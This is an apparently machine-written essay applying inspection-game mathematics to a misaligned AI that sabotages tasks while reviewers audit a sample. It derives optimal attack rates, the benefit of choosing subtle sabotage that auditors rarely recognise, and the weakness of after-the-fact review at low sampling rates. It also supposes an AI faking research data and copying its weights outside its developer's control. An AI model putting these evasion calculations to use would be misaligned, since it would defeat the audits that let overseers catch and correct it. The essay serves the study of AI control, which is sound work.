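# How the number of successes needed for catastrophe shapes an AI attacker's optimal rate

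## Attempts, audits and the number of successes a catastrophe needs

Organisations that hand work to AI systems usually cannot check all of it. An AI agent may write code, run experiments or answer customers thousands of times a month, while an expert can take hours to review one piece of work carefully. So reviewers check a sample. This is enough for ordinary mistakes, since a sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate and nobody needs to find every error. But if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with those of its developers and users, and is also capable enough to choose which tasks to do badly, its harmful acts are no longer spread randomly across its work.

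How often an AI attacker would act harmfully depends on how many harmful acts must succeed to cause a catastrophe. An AI that needs one success can wait for a good moment and behave well the rest of the time, but one that needs two hundred has to act often, which gives reviewers more chances to notice. This arithmetic applies to any AI whose harmful behaviour responds to the chance of detection, so calling it an "attacker" doesn't imply feelings or malice.

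### One deployment and its audits

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment of this kind, in which an AI company runs a research agent in a sealed data centre for about twelve hours and the agent returns a report that would have taken a person one to two weeks. Reports could easily arrive faster than people can verify them line by line.

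Suppose an AI works through N = 10,000 tasks and could do harm on any of them. Each task is an opportunity, and each task on which the AI acts harmfully is an attempt. The AI's attack rate, r, is the share of opportunities it turns into attempts, so at r = 1% it makes 100 attempts. Reviewers can audit B = 200 of the tasks, so the audit fraction is q = B/N = 2%.

An auditor can also look straight at a harmful act and miss it. Let d be the chance that an audit recognises a harmful act for what it is, and set it at 0.8. The catch probability, the chance that reviewers both audit a given attempt and recognise it, is then

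c = qd = 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.

Reviewers catch about one attempt in 62, so a single attempt goes undetected 98.4% of the time. If the AI makes 100 attempts, reviewers catch 1.6 on average.

This calculation assumes that reviewers pick tasks at random and that the AI cannot tell which ones they will pick. It also assumes the same d for every attempt, which favors the auditor because some harmful acts are harder to recognize than others, and a competent attacker would prefer those. A deleted database is easy to notice, but Buhl and colleagues worry about statements in a research paper that mislead without being technically false. For acts like that, d might be 0.1, which lowers c to 0.002, or one attempt in 500. The relevant d is therefore the recognition rate for the harmful acts a capable AI would choose, which may be far below the rate for ordinary blunders.

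Some attempts fail even without an audit, for instance because a colleague happens to rerun the experiment. An attempt that no audit stops succeeds with probability s. Under review before execution, the audit finishes before the act takes effect, so an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − c)s. If the audit comes afterwards, the attempt succeeds with probability s whatever the auditor finds, and a catch can only affect what the AI does next.

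| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Opportunities in the deployment | 10,000 |
| B | Audits that reviewers can afford | 200 |
| q | Audit fraction, B/N | 2% |
| d | Chance that an audit recognises a harmful act | 0.8 |
| c | Catch probability per attempt, qd | 0.016 |
| s | Chance that an attempt succeeds if nothing stops it | varies with the act |
| r | Attack rate, the share of opportunities with an attempt | the attacker's choice |
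| k | Successful attempts that a catastrophe needs | varies with the catastrophe |
| L | Response delay, from a harmful act to the moment when its detection stops further acts | varies with the organisation |

An auditor who finds an error may still be unable to tell whether the AI made it on purpose, because AI systems also make honest mistakes and a wrong figure in a results table looks the same either way. The auditor then needs a pooled test, which is a statistical test on the results of many audits together. It can show that errors are too frequent, or favour one direction too consistently, to be honest mistakes.

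### Three routes to a catastrophe

When k = 1, a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent that manages servers could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a machine outside the company's control, and no later audit would bring the copy back. Such a catastrophe can be much smaller than the end of civilisation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

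Plaut and colleagues also explain why standard learning theory handles this case badly. Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the gap between what it achieved and what a good reference policy would have achieved on the same inputs. The usual guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero, but an algorithm can meet it while making any number of very harmful mistakes, provided they become rare enough. They therefore multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. Each payoff is the probability of getting through one step without catastrophe, so the product is the probability of getting through all of them. A system with a 99.99% chance of surviving each of 10,000 tasks has an excellent average but only a 37% chance of surviving the whole series.

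*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a learner that is ignorant rather than hostile and can ask a mentor for help, so its algorithm offers little protection against an attacker. Its objective, limiting the probability of one catastrophic event, still applies when there is an attacker. The paper compares this with an additive objective, which limits the total amount of irreversible damage.

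Damage that accumulates belongs to the many-successes case. For example, an AI that does safety research might try to steer it towards a false conclusion. One faked measurement would achieve little because other experiments would contradict it, but two hundred small distortions, in any order, might mislead the whole research programme. Buhl and colleagues list fake data, misleading experimental set-ups, bugged code and false claims in the final paper as ways to do this. They write Z for the minimum number of individually bad actions needed for an unacceptable outcome, which is the same quantity as k.

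Their argument for safety then compares Z with the number of bad actions the agent can take in one run. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.5% (invented figures), the agent takes about 50 bad actions, well short of a Z of 200. Four such runs would reach 200 if their effects accumulated, so Buhl and colleagues have the company reset the data centre between runs. They still list coordination between runs as a way the argument could fail. They also acknowledge that a more capable system might find actions that each do more harm, and so need fewer of them. So k depends on the AI as well as on its surroundings, and it can fall during a deployment.

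In the unbroken-chain case, the attacker must complete k steps in sequence without the defender detecting any of them. Computer intrusion is the familiar example. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages: the intruder researches a target, builds a malicious payload, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and goes after the data. The paper calls this sequence a kill chain because a break at any stage stops the whole attempt. An AI agent inside a company might similarly have to find a password, use it, plant a back door and alter the logs before it could do what it set out to do.

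Both this intrusion and the slow corruption of research involve many acts, but being caught once has a different effect in each. A reviewer who finds one faked measurement may correct it as a mistake and leave the other 199 in place. A security team that finds the back door ends the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues infer that intruders have no built-in advantage over defenders, which is persuasive if the defender can see most of the stages. But in one illustrative campaign they describe, the same adversary tries in December, March and June, and in March reuses an exploit from December with a new means of delivery. Whether an AI gets a second try depends on what its developers do after they catch it.

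### Low stakes

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of "low-stakes" that bears directly on k. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, but do care about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. If the AI starts to behave badly, its developers keep training it on what it does, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

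The formal version considers T decisions in a row. At each one, compare any two outputs the AI might give, assuming good behaviour ever after, and let δ be the largest possible difference in expected value between them. In other words, δ is the most damage that one decision can do. Let L be the latency, the number of decisions that go by before training on a given decision can affect the AI's behaviour. (Christiano writes ρ for δ and k for L.) The low-stakes goal is to keep total regret, measured against an aligned system, to the order of

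δL√T,

where "of the order of" leaves out a constant factor. The product δL is the damage the AI can do before retraining catches up with it, and the bound means something only if δL is small beside everything at stake.

Because of correction, the bound grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. With δ = 1, L = 50 and a constant factor of one, the bound is 5,000 over 10,000 decisions, or half of the worst possible total. Over a million decisions it is 50,000, or 5% of the worst possible total. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for convex loss functions, which have no false minima for training to get stuck in. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano offered the bound for them as a reasonable expectation, without a proof.

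It also assumes a training signal that scores every decision correctly. Buhl and colleagues show that if a share ε′ of the AI's outputs stays wrong after training, regret is of the order of δL√T + δε′T, where the second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ε′ = 1% and the figures above, the second term overtakes the first at 25 million decisions. An attacker would aim for these errors, since retraining does not remove an act that the training signal scores as good work. Low stakes therefore rule out a sudden disaster but not a slow one. Christiano accepted that even in a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps, things can still go badly wrong if people do not understand the steps.

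A short derivation connects the definition to k. Suppose that a catastrophe requires total damage D. One act does at most δ, so k acts do at most kδ, and therefore

k ≥ D/δ.

If the response delay L is counted in tasks, at most about L harmful acts fit into it, and together they do at most δL damage. Stakes are low only if δL is much smaller than D, so L must be much smaller than D/δ, and hence much smaller than k.

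Let D be 1,000 units of damage and δ be 5, so that k is at least 200. If an organisation's response delay is 10 tasks, the attacker can do 5% of the necessary damage before anyone responds. If the delay is 300 tasks, the attacker can complete a burst of 200 acts before anyone responds to the first. Whether 200 is a large number of successes therefore depends on the organisation's response delay.

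A large k does not guarantee low stakes, though. Suppose a catastrophe requires 1,000 units of damage. One act does 900 units and can happen only once, while every other act does one unit. The catastrophe then takes 101 successes, but five of them can do 904 units of damage. At k = 1, a single act does all the damage, so no delay is short enough to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues say their safety argument fails in high-stakes settings, where retraining comes too late to help.

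Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons, also work with an amount and a time. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group to the agency proposed provisional figures in 1977 for the quantity of material that counts as significant, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The significant quantity corresponds to D, and the detection time is one component of L. The false-alarm figure is needed because measurement errors can look like diversion.

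### The same contrast across a society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly divides the ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. In her 2040 scenario, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have weakened institutions, and a cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse.

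The decisive hypothesis corresponds closely to k = 1. The accumulative hypothesis matches the many-successes case less closely, because the harm comes from many AI systems with no common plan, and because the disruptions amplify one another, so the fiftieth may do far more damage than the first. A count that treats all successes as equal misses this amplification. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of monitoring bodies that share data. The equivalents for a single company are review before execution for decisive risks and a pooled test for accumulative ones.

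In discussing latency, Christiano assumes that every decision eventually reaches the training process, and Buhl and colleagues have every action evaluated. Reviewers who audit 2% of tasks are in a weaker position, because most harmful acts never trigger a response. At c = 0.016, an attacker makes an average of 62.5 attempts up to and including the first one that reviewers catch. That is plenty for an AI that needs one success, but too few on average for one that needs two hundred. For a given k, how often the attacker should act depends on how the auditor uses B audits, and vice versa. This makes the problem an inspection game, which in game theory is a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone with a reason to break the rules.

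## The race between success and being caught

The simplest model holds the auditor's side fixed. Attempts are independent, and c and s are the same for each. Review happens before execution. The attacker wins if it gets k successes before the first catch, which ends the deployment.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also ends the contest at the first catch. An inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a fixed number of periods, and the other player can commit at most one violation per period. Because the number of inspections is fixed, attempts are not quite independent. A player who violates in more periods than the inspector leaves free is certain to be inspected during at least one violation. The effect of this dependence is small when attempts are few. If reviewers audit exactly 200 of 10,000 tasks, the probability that 100 attempts all escape audit is 13.1%, compared with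 13.3% if each task had an independent 2% chance of an audit.

### Why the attack rate cancels out

An attempt can end in three ways. Reviewers catch it with probability c, it succeeds with probability u = (1 − c)s, or it fails unnoticed. An unnoticed failure leaves the contest where it was, so only catches and successes decide anything. A short derivation follows from this. The chance that the next decisive attempt is a success is

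g = u/(u + c),

and the attacker needs k decisive attempts in a row to go its way, so

P(win) = g^k.

With c = 0.016, as in the earlier example, and s = 0.5, u is 0.492 and g is 0.969. An attacker wins 97% of the time if it needs one success, 53% if it needs 20, and 0.17% if it needs 200.

The attack rate r does not appear in the formula. On each opportunity, the AI succeeds with probability ru and reviewers catch it with probability rc, so doubling r doubles both and does not change their ratio. If the deployment goes on long enough, an AI that acts harmfully on every task will typically succeed or be caught sooner than one that does so on every thousandth task, but both have the same chance of winning.

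Real deployments do end, though, and an attacker that acts too rarely may run out of tasks. Suppose that there are N opportunities. Each produces a decisive attempt with probability r(u + c), and whether a decisive attempt is a success or a catch doesn't depend on when it happens. The two probabilities therefore multiply (again a derivation):

P(win by the deadline) = g^k × P(at least k decisive attempts in N opportunities).

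Only the second factor contains r, and it rises with r. Take k = 20 and N = 10,000, with c and s as before. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the attacker's chance of winning is less than one in a million, because it makes about ten attempts in all. At 0.5% it wins 47% of the time. At 1% it wins 53% of the time, which is already the ceiling set by g^k. In this model, a higher rate never lowers the attacker's chance of winning, although beyond some point it stops helping.

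An AI that needs 200 successes has to stay undetected through far more attempts than an AI that needs one, so its g^k is much smaller. Spacing the attempts out doesn't help, because the risk of the next attempt stays at 0.016 even after a hundred honest tasks. With a deadline, needing more successes calls for a higher rate. To expect 20 decisive attempts in 10,000 tasks, the AI must act on about 0.4% of them, and to expect 200 it must act on about 4%.

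Two older models of theft help separate how many acts a wrongdoer should commit from how fast to commit them. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, describes a burglar who gets away with each burglary with probability β and takes μ on average. If the police catch him, he loses everything he has taken. His best rule is to retire once his total reaches βμ/(1 − β). At β = 0.984, which corresponds to c = 0.016, that is 61.5 times the average take. An AI that needs 200 successes gains nothing from the first 62, so it carries on past the point where the burglar would retire. Neither the burglar nor the AI gains anything by waiting between acts.

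*Optimal Pilfering Policies for Dynamic Continuous Thieves* lets the thief choose how fast to steal. Stealing faster brings in more but raises the probability of arrest over time. A thief whose gain is proportional to the rate should steal as fast as possible or not at all. If his life is finite, he should abstain while young and steal at the maximum rate near the end, when the continuing punishment after an arrest has less time to run. A moderate, steady rate is best only for a risk-averse thief, whose gain rises less than proportionally with the rate. The AI in the race suffers no punishment beyond losing the contest, so it lacks these thieves' reason to wait.

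### Choosing acts by their ratio of risk to success

The attacker can still improve its chances by choosing what kind of harmful act to attempt. Since g = 1/(1 + c/u), it should prefer the kind with the lowest c/u. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes a similar rule that Gilliam and Fraser proposed for animals that risk being eaten while they feed, which is that they should forage where the ratio of mortality to feeding rate is lowest. Juvenile bluegill sunfish, for instance, leave open water when largemouth bass are present and feed in the shallows, where there is less food but also less danger.

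An AI might choose between a blunt kind of sabotage that works half the time (u = 0.5), with c = 0.016, and a subtle kind that works only one time in ten (u = 0.1) but that auditors recognise so rarely that c is 0.002. The subtle kind is better for the attacker, despite failing more often, because its ratio of c to u is 0.020, compared with 0.033 for the blunt kind. Choosing it over the blunt kind raises the chance of winning from 53% to 67% at k = 20, and from 0.17% to 1.9%, about elevenfold, at k = 200. The relative gain is larger at k = 200 because the advantage compounds with every success needed.

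Auditors have reason to worry about failures that look harmless. In the race, a failed attempt doesn't hurt the attacker unless reviewers recognise it as an attempt. Auditors who look only for damage will miss most subtle failed attempts, and after each one they miss, the attacker can try again without penalty.

### When the first catch is not the end

The assumption that one catch ends everything favours the defender. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access after it had built new evaluations, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and given users more control.

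Suppose that an attacker gets one second chance, so that only the second catch is final. The one permitted catch can come before any of the k successes, which adds k equally likely ways to win. The derivation gives

P(win) = g^k × [1 + k(1 − g)].

In the blunt example, this raises the attacker's chance from 97% to 99.9% at k = 1, from 53% to 86% at k = 20, and from 0.17% to 1.2% at k = 200. These figures assume nothing else changes after the first catch. If a company improves its monitoring before restoring access, as OpenAI did, the attacker will face a higher c the second time, and retraining may have removed the harmful behaviour. But if reviewers dismiss a caught attempt as an honest mistake and carry on as before, the full increase applies.

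### Review before and after execution

Reviewing actions after execution instead of before makes no difference for the first k − 1 successes. If reviewers catch any of these, the deployment ends before the attacker reaches its target, whether or not that act did harm. But the kth success completes the catastrophe, so even an audit a minute later cannot prevent it.

At that last stage the attacker wins with any success, audited or not, which has probability s. It loses only if reviewers catch an attempt that had failed anyway, which has probability (1 − s)c. With review after execution, then,

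P(win) = g^(k−1) × s/(s + (1 − s)c).

Let s = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so that auditors recognise nine attempts out of ten, which would take very thorough auditing. With k = 1, the attacker's probability of winning rises from 0.05 if review comes first to 0.53 if it comes afterwards.

The two formulas have the same denominator, since u + c and s + (1 − s)c both equal s + c − sc. The denominators cancel when one formula is divided by the other, so moving the review ahead of execution multiplies the attacker's chance by exactly 1 − c, whatever k is. This is a tenfold reduction at c = 0.9 but only a 1.6% reduction at c = 0.016.

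Early review helps most when k is small and auditors catch most attempts. When k is large, timing affects only the last factor in a long product, and the other factors have usually made the attacker's chance of success very small already. At c = 0.9 and k = 5, that chance is below one in 100,000 even if every review is late.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, can review a doctor's or hospital's claim before paying it, or review it afterwards and try to recover any overpayment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found few significant differences in how the two kinds of review work for those who carry them out or respond to them. But GAO's *Medicare* (2016) concluded that review before payment protects the programme better, because Medicare cannot collect every overpayment. In later testimony,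 GAO called review before payment generally more cost-effective at preventing improper payments.

Reviewers' incentives can still lead them to check claims after payment when they should check them before. By law, Medicare pays one group of contractors, the Recovery Auditors, out of the overpayments they recover, so outside a trial programme they could review claims only after payment. In 2013 and 2014, they did 85% of their reviews after payment, while another group of contractors did 98% of theirs before payment. GAO recommended that the agency that runs Medicare ask Congress to change the law, but as of January 2026 the agency had not done so.

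An overpayment is a milder case than the one in the formula, because Medicare recovers some of the money. The harm from catching an act late depends on whether auditors can still undo it. If they could reverse half of the acts they caught in the example with c = 0.9, the attacker's chance at k = 1 would fall from 0.53 to 0.29. If they could reverse all of them, late review would be as good as early review. Reverting a change to a program may come close to full reversal if nobody has run the changed version, but recalling a stolen file does not.

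AI companies now do much of their monitoring after the AI has acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI checks its most advanced training runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. Elsewhere, it sends a random 5% of the activity that passes a first automated screen for further review. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, and that it samples only 0.2% of some of this traffic.

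With an audit fraction of 0.2% and d = 0.8, c would be 0.0016. An attacker with s = 0.5 that needed one success would then win 99.8% of the time under late review and 99.7% under early review, so moving the review forward would achieve almost nothing. To make a real difference, early review would have to cover most of the acts that could do irreversible harm, which random sampling at such rates cannot do.

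### An attacker that cannot see its results

So far the attacker has stopped as soon as it had k successes, but often it would not know when it had them. An AI that fakes measurements to mislead a research programme may never learn which ones anyone believed. Resetting the data centre between runs, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would also prevent the agent from learning what its earlier acts achieved.

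Military planners have studied how much it helps to know whether an earlier shot succeeded. Suppose a missile destroys its target with probability 0.9 and a commander wants a 99% chance of success. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) points out that the commander can fire two missiles at once, or fire one, look, and fire the second only if the first missed. Both plans reach 99%, but the second uses 1.1 missiles on average instead of two. For an AI attacker, a surplus attempt is worse than a wasted missile, because it gives reviewers another chance to catch the attacker.

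Suppose, then, that the attacker must decide on a number of attempts, m, without seeing any results, and that it must stay uncaught until the end. This second condition fits the research example, where the discovery of one deliberate fake could lead people to throw out all the agent's work. The attacker chooses m to maximise

P(at least k successes in m attempts) × (1 − c)^m.

The first factor rises with m and the second falls, so somewhere in between there is a best number. For k = 1, the first factor is 1 − (1 − s)^m. Treating m as continuous and setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

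m = ln[1 + ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − c)] / [−ln(1 − s)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. This too is a derivation. When s and c are both small, the result is close to ln(1 + s/c)/s.

With s = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the formula gives 23.2, so the attacker should make 23 attempts. An attacker that is uncaught after 22 attempts has a 9.8% chance that all of them have failed. A 23rd attempt succeeds one time in ten, so it adds 0.98 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. It also carries a 1% risk of losing everything, which lowers that chance by 0.91 points. A 24th attempt would add only 0.89 points and subtract 0.92, so it isn't worth making.

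For k = 5 there is no comparably simple formula, but direct calculation gives 71 attempts. The table uses the same s and c to compare this attacker with one that sees each result and stops in time.

| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of attempts without seeing results | 23 | 71 |
| Chance of winning without seeing results | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Average number of attempts if it sees results | 9 | 38 |
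| Chance of winning if it sees results | 0.91 | 0.62 |

Hiding the results lowers the attacker's chance by about a fifth at k = 1 and by about a third at k = 5. It also makes the attacker act more often, which gives auditors more to find. Here, too, an attacker that needs more successes acts at a higher rate: over 10,000 tasks, it makes 23 attempts (0.23%) at k = 1 and 71 (0.71%) at k = 5.

An attacker that sees its results keeps going until it wins or loses, whatever the value of c, but one that cannot see them responds to audits. If it needs one success and reviewers raise c from 0.01 to 0.1, it should cut its attempts from 23 to 7, and its chance of winning falls to 25%. The higher c limits the total number of attempts but not their pace, so the attacker may as well make all seven on the first day.

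### What makes the rate matter

The attacker's rate doesn't affect its chance of succeeding before it is caught, because successes and catches both grow in proportion to the rate. The rate does matter if anything makes one grow faster than the other.

Opportunities are rarely equally risky. An attacker that seldom acts can keep to the safest tasks, but as r rises it must also use riskier ones, so its ratio of c to u gets worse. Similarly, the risk-averse thief gains less from each increase in the rate than from the one before. Pooled tests also favor a lower rate, because they make the risk of detection rise faster than the number of attempts.

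Exposure over time has the opposite effect. If reviewers might find an old back door on any day, even when the AI does nothing new, a slow attacker runs that risk for longer. *Dining in danger* (Schnedler‐Meyer and Andersen, 2024) models the same tension in lake fish. A fish that feeds less meets fewer predators, but it still uses energy to stay alive and can die of other causes. Its fitness in the model is its net energy gain divided by its total mortality, so the best strategy is usually neither to hide all the time nor to feed all the time.

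A response delay favours speed as well, since acts that fit into it escape the rule that one catch ends everything.

The race model also holds c fixed, although reviewers choose how much to audit. If they expected an attack on every task, they could expose it with a few audits and save the rest of their budget. Reviewers who expected no attacks would have little reason to audit, and the AI could then attack with almost no risk.

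## The equilibrium attack rate against random audits

Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so each would lose by being predictable, and both have to act at random. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out the rates for ticket checks on public transport. With an invented fare of €3, fine of €60 and cost of €1.50 per check, the company checks 5% of passengers, because the expected fine then equals the fare. Passengers dodge the fare 2.5% of the time, because the fines then just cover the cost of checking.

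This is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium dodging rate is the one at which the company gains nothing by checking more or less. Passengers' preferences don't determine it, because at a 5% chance of a check they don't care whether they pay or dodge. Similarly, an AI's equilibrium attack rate is the one at which auditors gain nothing by moving their audits.

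### From one violation to many

Game theorists began studying inspections for arms control. In Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed series of events, such as items from an assembly line under a limit on military production or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. The other player can commit at most one violation. Michael Maschler extended the game in 1966 to cases where one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain.

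Bernhard von Stengel then allowed the other player k violations, first in a 1991 technical report and later in *Recursive Inspection Games*, where each violation has a different reward. In one of his examples, nuclear material is stolen in a series of thefts, and the theft that completes a bomb brings the greatest reward. His periods, inspections and intended violations correspond to the N opportunities, B audits and k successes used here. As in the race model, the first catch ends the game, but in his model audits always detect a harmful act and every unaudited attempt succeeds. The AI sees each audit as it happens, while the auditors learn nothing about tasks they skip.

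The game repeats the same small contest on each task. Let V(N, B, k) be the AI's expected payoff with N tasks and B audits left and k successes still needed. Let w be the reward for the next success and f the penalty factor, so that an AI caught making an attempt loses f times what the attempt would have earned. The AI's payoffs on the next task are as follows.

| | AI works honestly | AI makes an attempt |
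|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | V(N−1, B−1, k) | −fw, and the game ends |
| Auditor does not audit | V(N−1, B, k) | w + V(N−1, B, k−1) |

If the auditor audits, the AI prefers to be honest, but then the auditor prefers to save the audit. If the auditor saves it, the AI prefers to attack, and then the auditor prefers to audit. So both must randomise, as long as the AI has something to gain and there are fewer audits than tasks.

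In his Theorem 1, von Stengel solves the whole series. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n, and w₁ to w_k for the rewards in the order in which the AI collects them. Also let

H(N, B) = C(N, 0)f^B + C(N, 1)f^(B−1) + … + C(N, B).

The AI's expected payoff is then

V(N, B, k) = [w₁C(N−1, B) + w₂C(N−2, B) + … + w_kC(N−k, B)] / H(N, B),

and the auditor audits the first task with probability H(N−1, B−1)/H(N, B). The rewards and k are absent from this second formula.

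### Only the last success pays

A catastrophe that needs k successes gives the attacker nothing for the first k − 1. So set the last reward to 1 and the others to zero, and let a catch cost the AI only its chance of winning, so that f = 0. All but the last term of H then vanish, and the AI's expected payoff becomes its probability of winning:

P(win) = C(N−k, B)/C(N, B).

The audit probability simplifies to B/N.

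To find the attack rate r on the first task, look for the rate at which the auditor does equally well by auditing or not. This is equation (8) in *Recursive Inspection Games*, which in the present case becomes

r = X/(X + Y), where X = V(N−1, B−1, k) − V(N−1, B, k) and Y = V(N−1, B, k−1).

X is what the AI gains if the auditor spends an audit on an honest task, and Y is its chance of winning after one more success. (For k = 1, Y is 1, because the AI has already won.) The rest is a short derivation. The winning probability has a second form, C(N−B, k)/C(N, k), and substituting it gives

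X = C(N−B−1, k−1)/C(N−1, k) and Y = C(N−B−1, k−1)/C(N−1, k−1).

Dividing one by the other leaves X/Y = k/(N−k), and therefore

r = k/N.

The attack probability does not depend on the number of audits. An AI that needs five successes in 100 tasks attacks the first task with probability 5%, whether reviewers can audit two tasks or fifty. This holds as long as k is at most N − B, because an AI that needs more successes than there are unaudited tasks cannot win.

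A small case confirms the formula. With ten tasks, two audits and three successes needed, V(9, 1, 3) is 0.667, V(9, 2, 3) is 0.417 and V(9, 2, 2) is 0.583. So X is 0.25 and r = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.583) = 0.3. At that attack rate, the AI wins with probability 0.467 whether or not the auditor audits the first task. An audit probability of 0.2 gives the AI the same chance of winning whether or not it attacks that task.

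The same rule applies on later tasks, using the number of successes the AI still needs and the number of tasks left. An AI that has two of its five successes after 50 of 100 tasks attacks on the next task with probability 3/50, or 6%. If it has none after 90 tasks, it attacks with probability 5/10, or 50%.

With N = 100 and B = 10, the AI wins with probability 0.90 if it needs one success, 0.58 if it needs five and 0.095 if it needs 20. The race formula with c = 0.1 and s = 1 gives similar values of 0.90, 0.59 and 0.12. In the deployment of 10,000 tasks and 200 audits, an AI that needs one success attacks at a rate of 0.01% and wins 98% of the time. An AI that needs 200 successes attacks at a rate of 2% and wins 1.7% of the time.

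### Two random draws

Auditing each task with probability equal to the audits left divided by the tasks left is equivalent to choosing B of the N tasks uniformly at random. Likewise, attacking each task with probability equal to the successes still needed divided by the tasks left is equivalent to independently choosing k of the N tasks uniformly at random. The AI wins if no task is in both sets, which has probability C(N−k, B)/C(N, B).

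Neither side can do better than drawing its tasks at random. If the AI attacks the first k tasks, it wins if all the audits fall later. If it instead waits until it has seen the last audit and then attacks, it wins if at least k tasks are left, which means that all the audits fell among the first N − k. Both strategies win with the same probability as a random draw, because a random audit schedule is equally likely to miss the first k tasks, the last k, or any other k. The auditor can't improve on a random draw either, since every choice of B tasks is equally likely to miss k tasks drawn at random.

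The equilibrium predicts the AI's chance of winning more reliably than its attack rate. An auditor who draws tasks at random limits the AI to that winning probability whatever the AI does, so the auditor doesn't have to trust any theory about the AI. But against random audits, an AI that makes all its attempts at the start does just as well as one that spreads them out at a rate of k/N. It has a reason to spread them out only if it expects auditors to notice a pattern and move their audits there. If auditors sample at a constant rate and never adapt, k/N still gives the number of successful attempts to expect from an AI that wins, but it is a poor guide to when they will happen.

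### When every success pays

If each success is worth something by itself, the attacker acts less often. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel works out two cases with equal rewards and no penalty. For k = 1, the attack rate on the first task is 1/N, as before. For k = N − B, where the attacker violates as often as it can, the rate is 1/(B + 1), regardless of N. For intermediate k, he found only complicated expressions.

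With no penalty, however, the calculation above extends to any k. The attack rate is then a weighted average of 1/N, 2/N and so on up to k/N, where i/N has weight C(N−1−i, B−1). The weights fall as i rises, and the rate is below k/N for any k above 1. With ten tasks, two audits and k = 3, the weights are 8, 7 and 6, and the rate is 0.19 instead of k/N = 0.3. The table compares the two versions for N = 100 and B = 10.

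| k | Attack rate if only the last success pays | Chance of winning | Attack rate if every success pays | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.90 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.58 | 2.8% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.095 | 7.2% | 7.6 |
| 90 | 90% | below 10⁻¹³ | 9.1% | 8.2 |

An attacker that keeps what it has earned can hold back early, because after the last audit it can collect a reward on every remaining task without risk, and any number of rewards is better than none. An attacker that needs 90 successes out of 100 tasks doesn't have this option, because it fails if it skips more than ten.

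So the number of harmful acts an AI wants to commit is a poor predictor of its attack rate. An AI that gains a little from each of 20 acts, perhaps by diverting some computing time to its own use, starts at an attack rate of about 7%, while one that gains nothing until all 20 succeed starts at 20%. The rate for damage that accumulates may fall between the two, if half the necessary damage is still of some use to the attacker.

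### What the auditor has to know about k

Auditors will seldom know k, the number of successes a catastrophe needs. This doesn't hurt them in this game, because the audit probability doesn't depend on k.

Dresher solved the two extreme cases, k = 1 and k = N − B, and gave the value of the game in each. According to von Stengel, Dresher did not compute the audit probabilities, or he would most likely have noticed that they were the same in both cases.

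The same property makes an unrealistic assumption in the model harmless. The stage game assumes that after each task both sides know which of the four outcomes occurred, but a real auditor who skips a task doesn't learn whether the AI attacked it. Von Stengel shows that the auditor doesn't need to know, because the best audit plan is the same whether the AI has k or k − 1 successes to come. If the AI has already finished, the auditor's choices no longer matter, so the auditor can keep following the same plan.

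Unlike the auditor, the AI knows what it did on the first task, and it can make its behaviour on the second depend on that. Von Stengel gives examples of several such patterns that are equally good for the AI, though none of them raises its expected payoff. Auditors therefore can't rely on seeing one particular sequence of attack rates, even from an AI that plays perfectly.

Von Stengel's Theorem 2 shows that, when every success brings some gain, the audit plan is independent of k only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to the gain from it. Suppose instead that the penalty is the same for every act and equal to the gain from winning, and that only the last success brings that gain. With three tasks and one audit, by the same indifference calculation as before, the auditor should audit the first task with probability 1/4 if the AI needs one success, but with probability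 1/7 if it needs two. An AI that needs two has to risk the penalty twice, so less auditing is needed to deter it on the first task.

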